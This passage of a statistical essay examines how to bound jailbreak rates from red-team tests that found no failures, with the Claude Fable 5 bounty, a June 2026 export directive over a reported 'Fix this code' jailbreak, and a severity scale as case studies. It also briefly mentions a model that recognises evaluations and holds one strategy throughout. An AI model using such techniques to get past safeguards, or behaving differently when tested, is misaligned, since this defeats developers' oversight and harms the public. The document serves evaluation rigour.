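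FAR.AI measures effort in money instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The costs differed by more than a factor of 100. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. These two results are censored at that budget, so the true cost could be much higher. A cost estimate can combine human work and automated queries, which makes it easier to compare a skilled person with a script. But the estimate will become outdated if the attacks get cheaper to run.

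## Claude Fable 5: counting harm categories

Claude Fable 5 was the subject of a dispute in June 2026 about which jailbreaks matter. It was one of the two models that FAR.AI could not reliably jailbreak within its budget. At launch, Anthropic said outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model because of a reported jailbreak.

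Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the strongest in the world at cybersecurity and offers only to selected partners. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 so that it could release the model to everyone. When the classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A jailbreak would therefore matter most if it gave the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserves for those partners.

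### The tests before launch

The 1,000 hours come from a bug bounty that Anthropic runs with Gray Swan, which hosts red-teaming contests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), participants in the public part of the bounty had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which the company believes took "on the order of 1,000 hours". They tried to get the model to carry out realistic hacking tasks, such as developing ransomware. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks most or all cyber tasks, and task-specific if it unblocks one.

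| Unit of trial | n | Zero-failure bound for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | about 100,000 | 0.003% |
| Hour | about 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Three days of continuous work | about 14 | 19% |

The last row is closest to Anthropic's standard, since the company expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That row assumes that the hourly success rate is constant and that bounty participants are as skilled as those experts. Anthropic doesn't report how many people took part in the bounty.

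The public participants also attacked a different system, Opus 4.8, which was protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe. A smaller private bounty targeted Fable 5 and received 2,000 submissions without a successful jailbreak of any kind, which gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate per submission. Participants in both contests could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and it completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

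The public bounty did produce two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. For two successes, the hourly bound comes from adding the Poisson probabilities of zero, one and two events:

e^(−λT) × (1 + λT + (λT)²/2) = 0.05

The solution is λT ≈ 6.3, so the upper bound for task-specific jailbreaks is about 0.63% per hour, twice the bound for universal ones.

Other outside testers tried to produce different events, and their results differed accordingly:

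| Tester | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed partner | A harmful answer to one message, using 30 public jailbreak techniques | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Harmful answers to single messages, using its own technique | Succeeded within a few hours |
| UK AI Security Institute | Reliable completion of long hacking tasks | Not achieved after about two more days |
| Trajectory Labs | Exploiting a flaw in the Firefox browser | Succeeded after five days of adapting an earlier attack |
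| 10a Labs | Creating ransomware | Failed in about 20 hours |

The first two rows concern the same final version of the safeguards. If each public technique is one trial, 30 trials without a successful jailbreak give an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of such techniques that work. That bound does not apply to techniques the Institute's experts wrote themselves.

Whether the Institute's two results amount to a universal jailbreak also depends on how the term is defined. Its technique already worked on single questions in several areas of hacking and sometimes got the model through multiple steps of an attack. Anthropic was counting long tasks, so at launch it described these results as progress towards a universal jailbreak. The Institute cautioned that its results were interim and that the time it took did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models.

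### The directive of 12 June

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not provide details of the threat.

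The export control directive arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government has not published its letter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that almost everything known about the episode was second-hand, much of it from people with a stake in it. The fullest public statement of the administration's case came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. According to *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, in Tom's Hardware, he wrote that a trusted partner had got past the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. Sacks considers a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon serious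 by definition. He alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Officials gave other reasons too. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls, although a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. According to CyberScoop, the reasoning was that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. A single source quoted in Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

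In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it had seen identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if everyone had to recall models over such findings, nearly all new releases would halt.

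Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, also thought the directive was misguided. According to Fortune (2026), she summed up the technique as "Fix this code". She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model less useful to defenders.

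Anthropic trained a new classifier, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris was therefore partly right about the drawbacks of a fix.

The 99% applies to one known technique, and the post doesn't give the number of trials. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

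### How a narrow jailbreak fits with a zero for universal ones

Most methods that unblock one task are not universal, so finding no universal jailbreaks puts no limit on the number of narrow ones. Suppose attackers find narrow jailbreaks at a rate of 0.2% per hour, as in the public bounty, and suppose they find one universal jailbreak for every 20 narrow ones. A 1,000-hour test would then produce two narrow jailbreaks on average and no universal one about 90% of the time.

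Before anyone in government raised concerns, the system card had reported narrow jailbreaks, including the two from the bounty and the Firefox exploit. If any bypass of the classifiers counts as a failure, the safeguards had failed before launch, but if only a universal jailbreak counts, Amazon's report did not necessarily change the number of failures.

A narrow jailbreak can still be evidence about the chance of a universal one. The Institute's testers began with single questions and extended the same approach to longer attacks. An attacker might also combine several narrow methods, as two winners of Anthropic's 2025 demo did. A developer that reports only universal jailbreaks leaves out this evidence.

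A narrow jailbreak can also be harmful. A method that reveals one unknown flaw in software used by millions of people would be extremely narrow and very dangerous. Anthropic's stronger argument is that Amazon's method gave no special capability. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

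This is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked on harder targets. A more informative test would count how many vulnerabilities the technique reveals among those that only a Mythos-class model can find. Reports also conflict on how far the bypass reached. Axios' sources said that Amazon had accessed portions of Mythos that pose a threat, while Fox Business reported that the workaround "opened the full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. If Fox Business is correct, the jailbreak would be close to universal and Anthropic's figure of zero would be wrong.

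Soon after Fable 5 launched, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it by getting answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that this was not a real jailbreak. It said some of the answers had come from another model and the rest contained only general, public information. Pliny counted overcoming the model's refusals as a success, while Anthropic required bypassing the classifiers and getting meaningful help with something dangerous.

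*One Jailbreak Made Headlines* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security company 0DIN found 11 previously known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN counted 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7, which suggests that the safeguards improved. The 11 successes on Fable 5 don't contradict the unnamed partner's result of zero successes with 30 public techniques, since the two testers may have used different techniques, requests and grading.

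### The draft severity scale

After the episode, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

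| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

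A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth. An assessor therefore needs to try one technique on a range of tasks to score its breadth. Together, those tasks make up a single trial, as the target questions did in Anthropic's earlier bounties.

The score will depend on which tasks the assessor chooses. The draft lists nine kinds of activity that Fable 5 should always block, from ransomware to attacks on the internet's core infrastructure, and these could serve as a fixed set. Without a fixed set, an assessor who tries a technique on ten similar coding flaws might call it broad, while another who tries it on ransomware, phishing and industrial sabotage might call it narrow. Anthropic applies the axis to individual vulnerabilities and to types of vulnerability, so assessors also have to decide how much ten flaws of one type should count.

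Breadth is only one part of the total score. A narrow jailbreak that gives experts a major advantage can score as highly as a broad one that gives a smaller advantage. An assessor can also raise the final level above the total, but can't lower it below. They might raise it, for instance, if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. A test that finds no universal jailbreaks could therefore still find a critical one, so a count of zero universal jailbreaks would support a different claim from a count of zero critical ones.

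A score of 0 for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. If Anthropic is right that weaker models can do the same work, Amazon's technique is merely informational, however many tasks it unblocks. If an assessor finds even a small gain, the other three scores count too. "Fix this code" needs little skill and is now public, so it would probably score highly for ease and discoverability. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore raise the rating by several levels.

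A jailbreak's rating can also change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had found the flaw before any other tool could. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output gives no capability gain and the rating falls to CJS-0. Ratings can also rise, because a secret technique scores higher for discoverability once someone publishes it. A developer who reports no critical jailbreaks should therefore give the date of the assessment, since the count could change without a new attack or a change to the model.

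At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak. In the system card for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, it reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". The newer statement could be true even if there were a universal jailbreak rated below critical, so readers can't treat the two statements as repeated measurements of the same thing.

### Ten categories of 52 prompts

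Breadth measures how many kinds of harm one technique unblocks. A developer can also measure how many kinds of harm a safeguard reliably blocks, so the harm category could be the unit of trial. Suppose a developer writes 52 independent prompts in each of ten categories, such as cyberattacks, chemical weapons and fraud, and none of the 520 gets a harmful answer.

| What the bound limits | Calculation | Upper bound |
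|---|---|---|
| The average failure rate over the ten categories | 1 − 0.05^(1/520) | 0.57% |
| The failure rate in one category | 1 − 0.05^(1/52) | 5.6% |
| The failure rate in each category, with all ten bounds correct at once | 1 − 0.005^(1/52) | 9.7% |
| The share of a wider set of categories in which 52 prompts would produce a failure | 1 − 0.05^(1/10) | 26% |

The pooled bound of 0.57% applies to the average failure rate across the ten categories. It holds even if some categories are weaker than others, for the same reason that the bound for the average attacker holds when attackers differ in skill. But it gives every category equal weight. If half of all harmful requests in real use concern cyberattacks, weaknesses there matter five times as much as in the test, and the bound on the overall failure rate rises to 2.8%.

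Pooling also hides weak categories. Suppose the safeguard never fails in nine categories but fails on 3% of prompts about chemical weapons. There would still be about a 20% chance of seeing no failures in the 52 chemical weapons prompts, and the developer would then report an upper bound of 0.57%. That bound would be correct for the average failure rate, which is 0.3%, but someone who wants help with chemical weapons would face a failure rate ten times as high as the average.

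A developer can make this worse by adding easy categories. Ten more categories, with 52 prompts each and no failures, would halve the pooled bound to 0.29% without adding evidence about chemical weapons.

For a claim about chemical weapons alone, the right figure is 5.6%, which is based on only the 52 chemical weapons prompts. To lower it to the pooled 0.57%, the developer would need 520 prompts in that category, or 5,200 to do the same for all ten categories.

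The 9.7% bound is for a developer who publishes a separate bound for every category and wants the whole list to be right. With ordinary 95% bounds for ten independent categories, the chance that all ten hold could be as low as 60%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% chance of error by the number of bounds, so each of the ten has at most a 0.5% chance of being too low. The chance that any of them is too low can't exceed the sum of these chances, 5%, even if results in different categories are correlated.

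A developer who wants only one number for the worst category can avoid the correction by always quoting the highest of the ten ordinary bounds. The category with the highest true failure rate has at most a 5% chance of getting a bound that is too low, and the highest bound is at least as large as that category's bound. With no failures anywhere, all ten bounds are 5.6%, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that no category fails more than 5.6% of the time. The developer must also quote the highest bound when some categories have failures, because quoting 5.6% for only the categories without failures would bring back the problem that the correction addresses.

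The 26% bound applies when the ten categories are treated as a sample from a larger set that includes untested harms. Each category is then one trial, so testing more prompts per category does not lower the bound. As with attack strategies, the tested categories are rarely a random sample. Developers usually choose the ones they consider most important and have often trained the safeguard on them, so the share of weak categories outside the list could be well above 26%.

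Most of these figures depend on how the categories are divided. If the developer splits each category in two, the test has 20 categories of 26 prompts. The pooled bound stays at 0.57%, but the bound for one category rises to 10.9% and the simultaneous bound to 20.6%. The bound for an untested category falls from 26% to 13.9%, although the developer has sent no new prompts. It is therefore safer to fix the categories before testing and to base them on differences that matter to the safeguard or to the people it protects.

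### Categories in the Fable 5 system card

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 contains an example of both kinds of reporting. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, one message at a time. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.94% of the time, with a margin of 0.21 percentage points. In a separate table for child safety, the figure is 100%.

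The pooled failure rate is about 3.1%, but the rates in individual areas could be very different. If all areas have equal weight and child safety is one of them, the model fails 3.3% of the time on average in the other 15. The pooled rate would be the same if the model failed on 49% of requests in one area and on none in the other 15. Anthropic's written discussion mentions some weaknesses, such as overly specific guidance about illegal drugs, but the pooled rate doesn't show how large they are.

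The child safety result has zero failures, so a reader might want a bound for it. Anthropic gives no number of trials alongside the percentage, but the margins of error allow a rough estimate. For a failure rate p with a conventional 95% margin,

n ≈ p(1 − p) × (1.96 / margin)²

An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, failed on 0.12% of the child safety requests, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points, which implies about 2,000 responses. If Fable 5 was tested on the same number of responses, zero failures put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.15%. The same method gives about 26,000 responses for Fable 5's pooled test, or 1,600 per area, so 2,000 for child safety is at least plausible.

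Those 2,000 responses are probably not independent. If Anthropic translated each request into all seven languages, there were only about 290 different requests. If the model also treats a request the same way in every language, the bound would be 1.0%. A reader who singled out child safety because it had no failures should also apply the Bonferroni correction for all 16 areas, which raises the bound to about 0.29% for 2,000 independent responses and 2.0% for 290 independent requests.

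Even then, the result covers only single messages. Anthropic says elsewhere in the card that the model has room for improvement in some areas of child safety. For conversations of several messages, it publishes a separate score for each risk area but warns against comparing the scores, because some areas have harder grading criteria. Pooling them would combine different definitions of failure as well as different categories.

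The October 2025 jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, avoids some of these problems. It compares how often a model gives acceptable answers with and without a jailbreak, and reports the difference for each hazard as well as overall. Readers can see whether a small overall change comes from small changes in every hazard or from one hazard where the safeguards fail.

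## Converting a bound from one unit to another

In most of the tests so far, counting smaller trials gave a smaller bound on the failure rate, whether the tester counted responses instead of prompts or queries instead of attackers. Part of the gap exists only because a single prompt gives an attacker fewer chances than a whole campaign. Converting both bounds to the same unit shows how much of the gap remains.

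In the invented campaign, 100 attackers sent 200 prompts each and nobody got a harmful answer. The bound was 0.015% per prompt and about 3% per attacker. If prompts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that an attacker gets at least one harmful answer from m prompts is

1 − (1 − p)^m

With m = 200 prompts per attacker, the per-prompt bound converts to 2.95% per attacker, exactly the figure from counting attackers. The figures match because both calculations solve the same equation. The per-prompt bound comes from (1 − p)^20,000 = 0.05. An attacker's 200 prompts are all clean with probability (1 − p)^200, so the prompts of all 100 attackers are clean with probability ((1 − p)^200)^100, which is also (1 − p)^20,000.

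If prompts were independent, the choice of unit would make no difference once the bounds were converted. The choice matters because one attacker's prompts depend on one another and because real attackers may differ from the tested ones.

One way they can differ is in how much they try. After N independent prompts without a failure, the bound for an attacker who sends m prompts is

1 − 0.05^(m/N)

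With N = 20,000, the bound is 2.95% for 200 prompts, 13.9% for 1,000 and 78% for 10,000. A developer could correctly publish either 0.015% per prompt or 78% per 10,000 prompts from the same test, under the same assumptions.

### Why counting attackers tolerates dependence

Some limits on the conversion hold even when prompts are not independent. Let P be the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in m prompts, and p the average chance per prompt. Then

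p ≤ P ≤ m × p

P equals p when an attacker's prompts all succeed or fail together. When p is small, independent prompts give a P close to its maximum of 200p. For p = 0.015%, independence gives 2.95% and the maximum is 3.0%.

If prompts are correlated, assuming independence makes the per-prompt bound too low but the conversion to attackers too pessimistic. The two errors cancel for an attacker who sends exactly as many prompts as the tested attackers did.

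Changing the assumption about independence partway through a conversion gives a meaningless result. If all 200 of an attacker's prompts always have the same outcome, the test has only 100 independent trials, one per attacker, so the bound is 2.95% both per prompt and per attacker. Putting that per-prompt bound into the formula for independent prompts would wrongly give 99.75% per attacker.

Counting attackers avoids both errors. If attackers are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is (1 − P)^100, which gives a bound of 2.95% on P. The calculation doesn't involve individual prompts. P already includes the effect of an attacker repeating one prompt 200 times, learning from every refusal or giving up halfway.

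The attacker count can't be used to predict what would happen if attackers sent more prompts. The table below uses the beta-binomial model from the Claude 2 example. Each attacker's prompts form a group, and r is the correlation between prompts within a group.

| Correlation r | Bound per prompt | Attacker with 200 prompts | Attacker with 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015% | 2.95% | 78% |
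| 0.001 | 0.016% | 2.95% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 0.027% | 2.95% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.10% | 2.95% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 2.95% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 2.95% | 2.95% | 2.95% |

Even a correlation of 0.001 cuts the value in the last column by more than half. With no failures, the developer can't estimate r and so can't tell which row applies.

The 78% is an upper bound if each attacker has a fixed chance of success per prompt, even if that chance varies between attackers. The 10,000 prompts make up 50 blocks of 200. An attacker who fails in one block is more likely to be weak, and so is at least as likely to fail in the next block as in the first. The chance of failing in all 50 is therefore at least 0.9705^50, or 22%, which leaves at most a 78% chance of any success.

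This upper limit does not hold if attackers learn as they go, because a test that stopped each attacker at 200 prompts would never reveal a method that takes 5,000 prompts to develop.

### Shared operators, tools and methods

The attacker count overstates the number of independent trials when attackers are not independent. The simplest case is one person with several accounts. If one operator ran 40 of the 100 accounts and carried lessons between them, the test had 61 independent attackers, and the bound rises from 2.95% to 4.8%.

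Shared tools are harder to correct for. Suppose all 100 people ran the same attack program and all failed because the safeguard detects its prompts. The right bound then depends on which future attackers it is meant to cover. For those who use the same program, the test contains 100 trials of what different people can do with it, so 2.95% may still be right. But the test contains only one trial for attackers who use a different program, and their bound is 95%. If the 100 people had instead used ten unrelated programs, the bound for an eleventh would be 25.9%.

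Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, a term that Hurlbert (1984) introduced in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. One of his examples compares how fast maple leaves decompose at two depths in a lake. A researcher puts eight bags of leaves at one spot 1 metre down and eight more at one spot 10 metres down. A statistical test on the 16 bags can show that the two spots differ. With only one spot at each depth, it can't show that depth is the reason, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much.

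Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistics to generalise beyond their samples. He attributes the error to the combination of a design and an analysis. The eight bags are valid measurements of their own spot, and the error arises only when the researcher generalises from them to the whole depth. Likewise, 20,000 clean prompts show how a safeguard handled these 100 attackers, but they are not 20,000 trials of attackers in general.

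Even when attackers work separately, their attempts can amount to fewer independent trials if they use the same methods. According to Sharma and colleagues, none of the successful attacks in Anthropic's 2024 bounty used established universal methods such as many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Those methods leave the harmful intent visible. If many participants tried them and the filters blocked them all because of that visible intent, the failures would count for little more than one trial of each method.

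The common cause can also lie in the model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur considers a model that infers it is being tested and follows a single strategy for the whole evaluation. New testers with new methods can't reveal more than that strategy allows, so a hundred campaigns without a failure might show only that the model recognises a test.

### One campaign, one trial

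Kaur's rule that an adaptive campaign is a single trial follows from the same reasoning. Counting each prompt in a campaign as a trial multiplies n by the campaign's length. Kaur calls this the most likely way to misapply the paper's framework in the evaluator's favour.

The rule is safe if the campaigns are independent and resemble those in the claim, but it discards information when campaigns differ in length. Suppose that 50 of the 100 attackers sent 20 prompts each and the other 50 sent 380 each, for the same total of 20,000. The rule gives a bound of 2.95% for a new attacker from this mix. For a campaign of 380 prompts, only 50 trials are long enough, so the bound is 5.8%. For a campaign of 20 prompts, all 100 attackers count, because the longer campaigns also began with 20 clean prompts. The bound is again 2.95%, and the 18,000 clean prompts that followed do not lower it.

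A statistical model can recover some of this information. In an exposure-based model, the chance of success per prompt or per hour is constant, as in the Poisson bound for the classifier tests. In a hierarchical model, each attacker has a separate chance of success, drawn from a common distribution. The beta-binomial is one such model, and it reduces to the exposure-based calculation when r = 0.

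| Method | Bound for a 20-prompt campaign | Bound for a 380-prompt campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Counting campaigns of at least that length | 2.95% | 5.8% |
| Constant chance per prompt (r = 0) | 0.30% | 5.5% |
| Beta-binomial, r = 0.1 | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| Beta-binomial, r = 0.5 | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| Each attacker's prompts always agree (r = 1) | 2.95% | 2.95% |

For short campaigns, the exposure-based model gives a bound about a tenth of the one from counting campaigns. The reduction for long campaigns is smaller and comes from including some evidence from the short ones.

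These gains depend on the assumption that attackers don't improve with practice. If success becomes possible only after 100 prompts, the 50 short campaigns provide no evidence about the long ones, and 5.8% is the right bound. A campaign's length may also depend on how well it is going. If weak attackers tend to quit early, the short campaigns mostly show what weak attackers can do. A developer who uses a statistical model should therefore also publish the number of campaigns and the length of each, so that readers can try other assumptions.

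Hurlbert allowed for exceptions in a reply to a critic twenty years after his original paper, pointing out that valid tests exist for certain types of experiment without replicated treatments.

The rule also doesn't measure how much evidence each trial provides. One clean campaign can be substantial evidence of safety even though it gives a zero-failure bound of 95%. In an illustration by Kaur, the same kind of campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. A clean campaign then has probability 0.1 if the system is unsafe and 0.9 if it is safe, so observing one multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. Matching that would take roughly 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list on which an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one fails once in 2,000.

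If a campaign would break a vulnerable system 90% of the time and a safe one 85% of the time, five failed campaigns multiply the odds that the system is safe by only 7.6. Testers can measure the first rate by attacking a system they know to be vulnerable. The second is harder to measure because they would first need a system they know to be safe.

### Trials that share the same questions

In many jailbreak tests, every attacker faces the same target questions, so results are correlated within each question as well as within each attacker.

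Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar design, in which researchers tested many people on the same short list of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. Herbert H. Clark objected to this in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Treating the words as fixed means treating them as the only words of interest, so the results may not hold for another list. To generalise, researchers have to treat the words as a sample too, and testing more people doesn't make that sample larger.

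In the invented campaign, if another 100 attackers also tried and failed, the bound per attacker would fall from 2.95% to 1.5%. The bound for an untested harm category would stay at 45%, because the test would still cover only five categories.

Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, the fallacy made the usual tests report nonexistent effects at least ten times as often as they should have. Stricter tests that allow for differences between both people and words were very conservative when the words differed little or when the treatment affected everyone similarly. Counting campaigns can also be too conservative, because it assumes maximum dependence within each campaign even where there is little.

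Raaijmakers (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, says Clark's critique profoundly affected how researchers analysed such studies. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, argues for multilevel (hierarchical) models in place of separate analyses by person and by item. A jailbreak tester could represent both attackers and questions in one such model. After a test with no failures, though, the tester would have to get the variation among attackers and among questions from other data, as with r.

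### Miles without a fatal crash

For some technologies, a small unit of exposure works well. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They took the mile as the trial. If R is the chance of completing a mile without a failure and C is the confidence level, the number of failure-free miles required is

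n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

Solving the zero-failure formula for n gives the number of failure-free trials needed to support a given bound. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Showing the same for reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common, would take 3.9 million miles without an injury.

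A bound per mile is easy to convert because the benchmark for human drivers is already a rate per mile, and a car's owner can estimate how far it will travel. At 10,000 miles a year, the human rate is about one death in 9,200 car-years. Jailbreak testers have no accepted rate of harmful answers per prompt to compare against, and nobody knows how many prompts a future attacker will send.

Even miles are not automatically independent, because a hundred cars with the same software share its faults and so are less varied than a hundred human drivers. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a short reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, pointed out that a comparison with human drivers also requires the same range and frequency of conditions, such as roads and weather, that they face. A developer can try to meet that requirement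 by choosing routes that resemble ordinary traffic. In jailbreak testing, however, an attacker looks for the conditions in which a safeguard fails, so even a perfect sample of ordinary prompts would leave out the ones that matter most.

### When an attacker needs every step

So far, one success has been enough for the attacker, and dependence between attempts has reduced the attacker's chances. The opposite happens when a harmful project requires many successes in a row. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a useful answer at each of ten steps, the results at the two extremes are:

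| What the attacker needs | Steps are independent | Steps succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| A useful answer to at least one step | 99.99% | 60% |
| Useful answers to all ten steps | 0.6% | 60% |

If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. That is a hundredth of the 60% in the next column, though the chance per step is the same. In the beta-binomial model, the chance of getting all ten is 3.6% at r = 0.1 and 26% at r = 0.5, so assuming independence makes the figure several times too low even when the correlation is modest.

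Sharma and colleagues use a more detailed version of this calculation in their model of how much the filters would hinder someone making a weapon. The model applies the 60% chance of full detail and 40% chance of half detail at every step. Full detail gives the attacker a 95% chance of completing the step, and half detail gives 50%. The average chance of completing a step is therefore

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

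With filters, the attacker's chance of succeeding at all 50 independent steps is 0.77^50, or about 0.0002%. Without filters, the attacker gets full detail every time and succeeds with probability 0.95^50, or 7.7%. The filters reduce the average chance of success by a factor of about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold from simulated runs of the same model.

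Now suppose that a method that gets full detail on one question gets it on all of them, so the level of detail is the same at every step. Given that level of detail, the attacker still completes or fails each step independently. The chance of finishing all 50 steps becomes almost exactly 0.6 × 7.7%, or 4.6%, so the filters reduce the attacker's chances by a factor of only 1.7. Nearly all of the reduction in the published model comes from assuming that the filters' successes at different steps are independent.

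This assumption is hard to reconcile with the danger the filters are meant to prevent, because with a universal jailbreak the steps would largely succeed together. The pattern of answers in the bounty also suggests some correlation.

Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration and list independence among its simplifying assumptions. They also note that non-experts could probably recover from some errors by asking follow-up questions, which would raise the chance of success. But the 60% comes from the bounty's best attacker, so it probably overstates what most attackers could do.

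In the model, every step is also equally difficult. If steps are independent and their average success rate is fixed, unequal difficulty lowers the chance of completing them all. With five steps at 90% and five at 30%, the average is still 60%, but the chance of getting all ten answers falls from 0.6% to 0.14%. The bounty's questions varied widely in difficulty, so a single hard step could stop many attackers.

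A developer with such results could estimate both effects from the record of which questions each report answered. The overall success rate for each question would show how much difficulty varies, and the pattern within reports would show how strongly success on one question is correlated with success on the others.

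## Which unit fits which safety claim

Developers rarely publish a zero-failure bound. They usually state a conclusion in words, such as that their safeguards block most attacks or that misuse risk is low, and leave readers to work out which event, unit and population it depends on. The table lists all three for the main kinds of claim in documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 and 2026. The last two columns describe common practice, and some documents do better.

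| Claim | Failure event | Unit of trial | Target population | Usually published | Often missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards block a given share of attempts | One harmful response | Prompt or response | Attack prompts like those tested | A percentage, sometimes with a margin of error | The number of independent prompts and how testers chose them |
| Testers found no universal jailbreak in a given number of hours | One method answers most or all target questions | Attacker, or a campaign of stated length | Attackers with similar skill, tools and time | Total hours or queries | The number of attackers and the hours each one spent |
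| Known jailbreaks are narrow | One technique unlocks many tasks | Technique, tried on a fixed set of tasks | Techniques that attackers will use | Descriptions of a few cases | Results for every task, including the most dangerous |
| Jailbreaks are costly to find | An attacker succeeds within a given budget | Attacker, with time or money recorded | Attackers willing to spend that much | How long successful attackers took | How long unsuccessful attackers tried |
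| Monitoring will stop attackers in time | An attacker finishes the harmful work before the developer intervenes | A whole misuse attempt, or one jailbreak from first use to repair | People misusing the deployed system, perhaps through several accounts | A description of the monitoring | Detection rates and response times |
| Misuse risk is acceptably low | Severe harm that the model helped to cause | A year of deployment | Everyone who might misuse the model, by any route | A judgement in words | The expected number of attempts, and their chance of success with and without the model |

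### Percentages of attacks blocked

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra failed on the other 8.5%, the zero-failure formula doesn't apply. Someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time if the attempts were independent, and less often if the failures were concentrated in a few requests.

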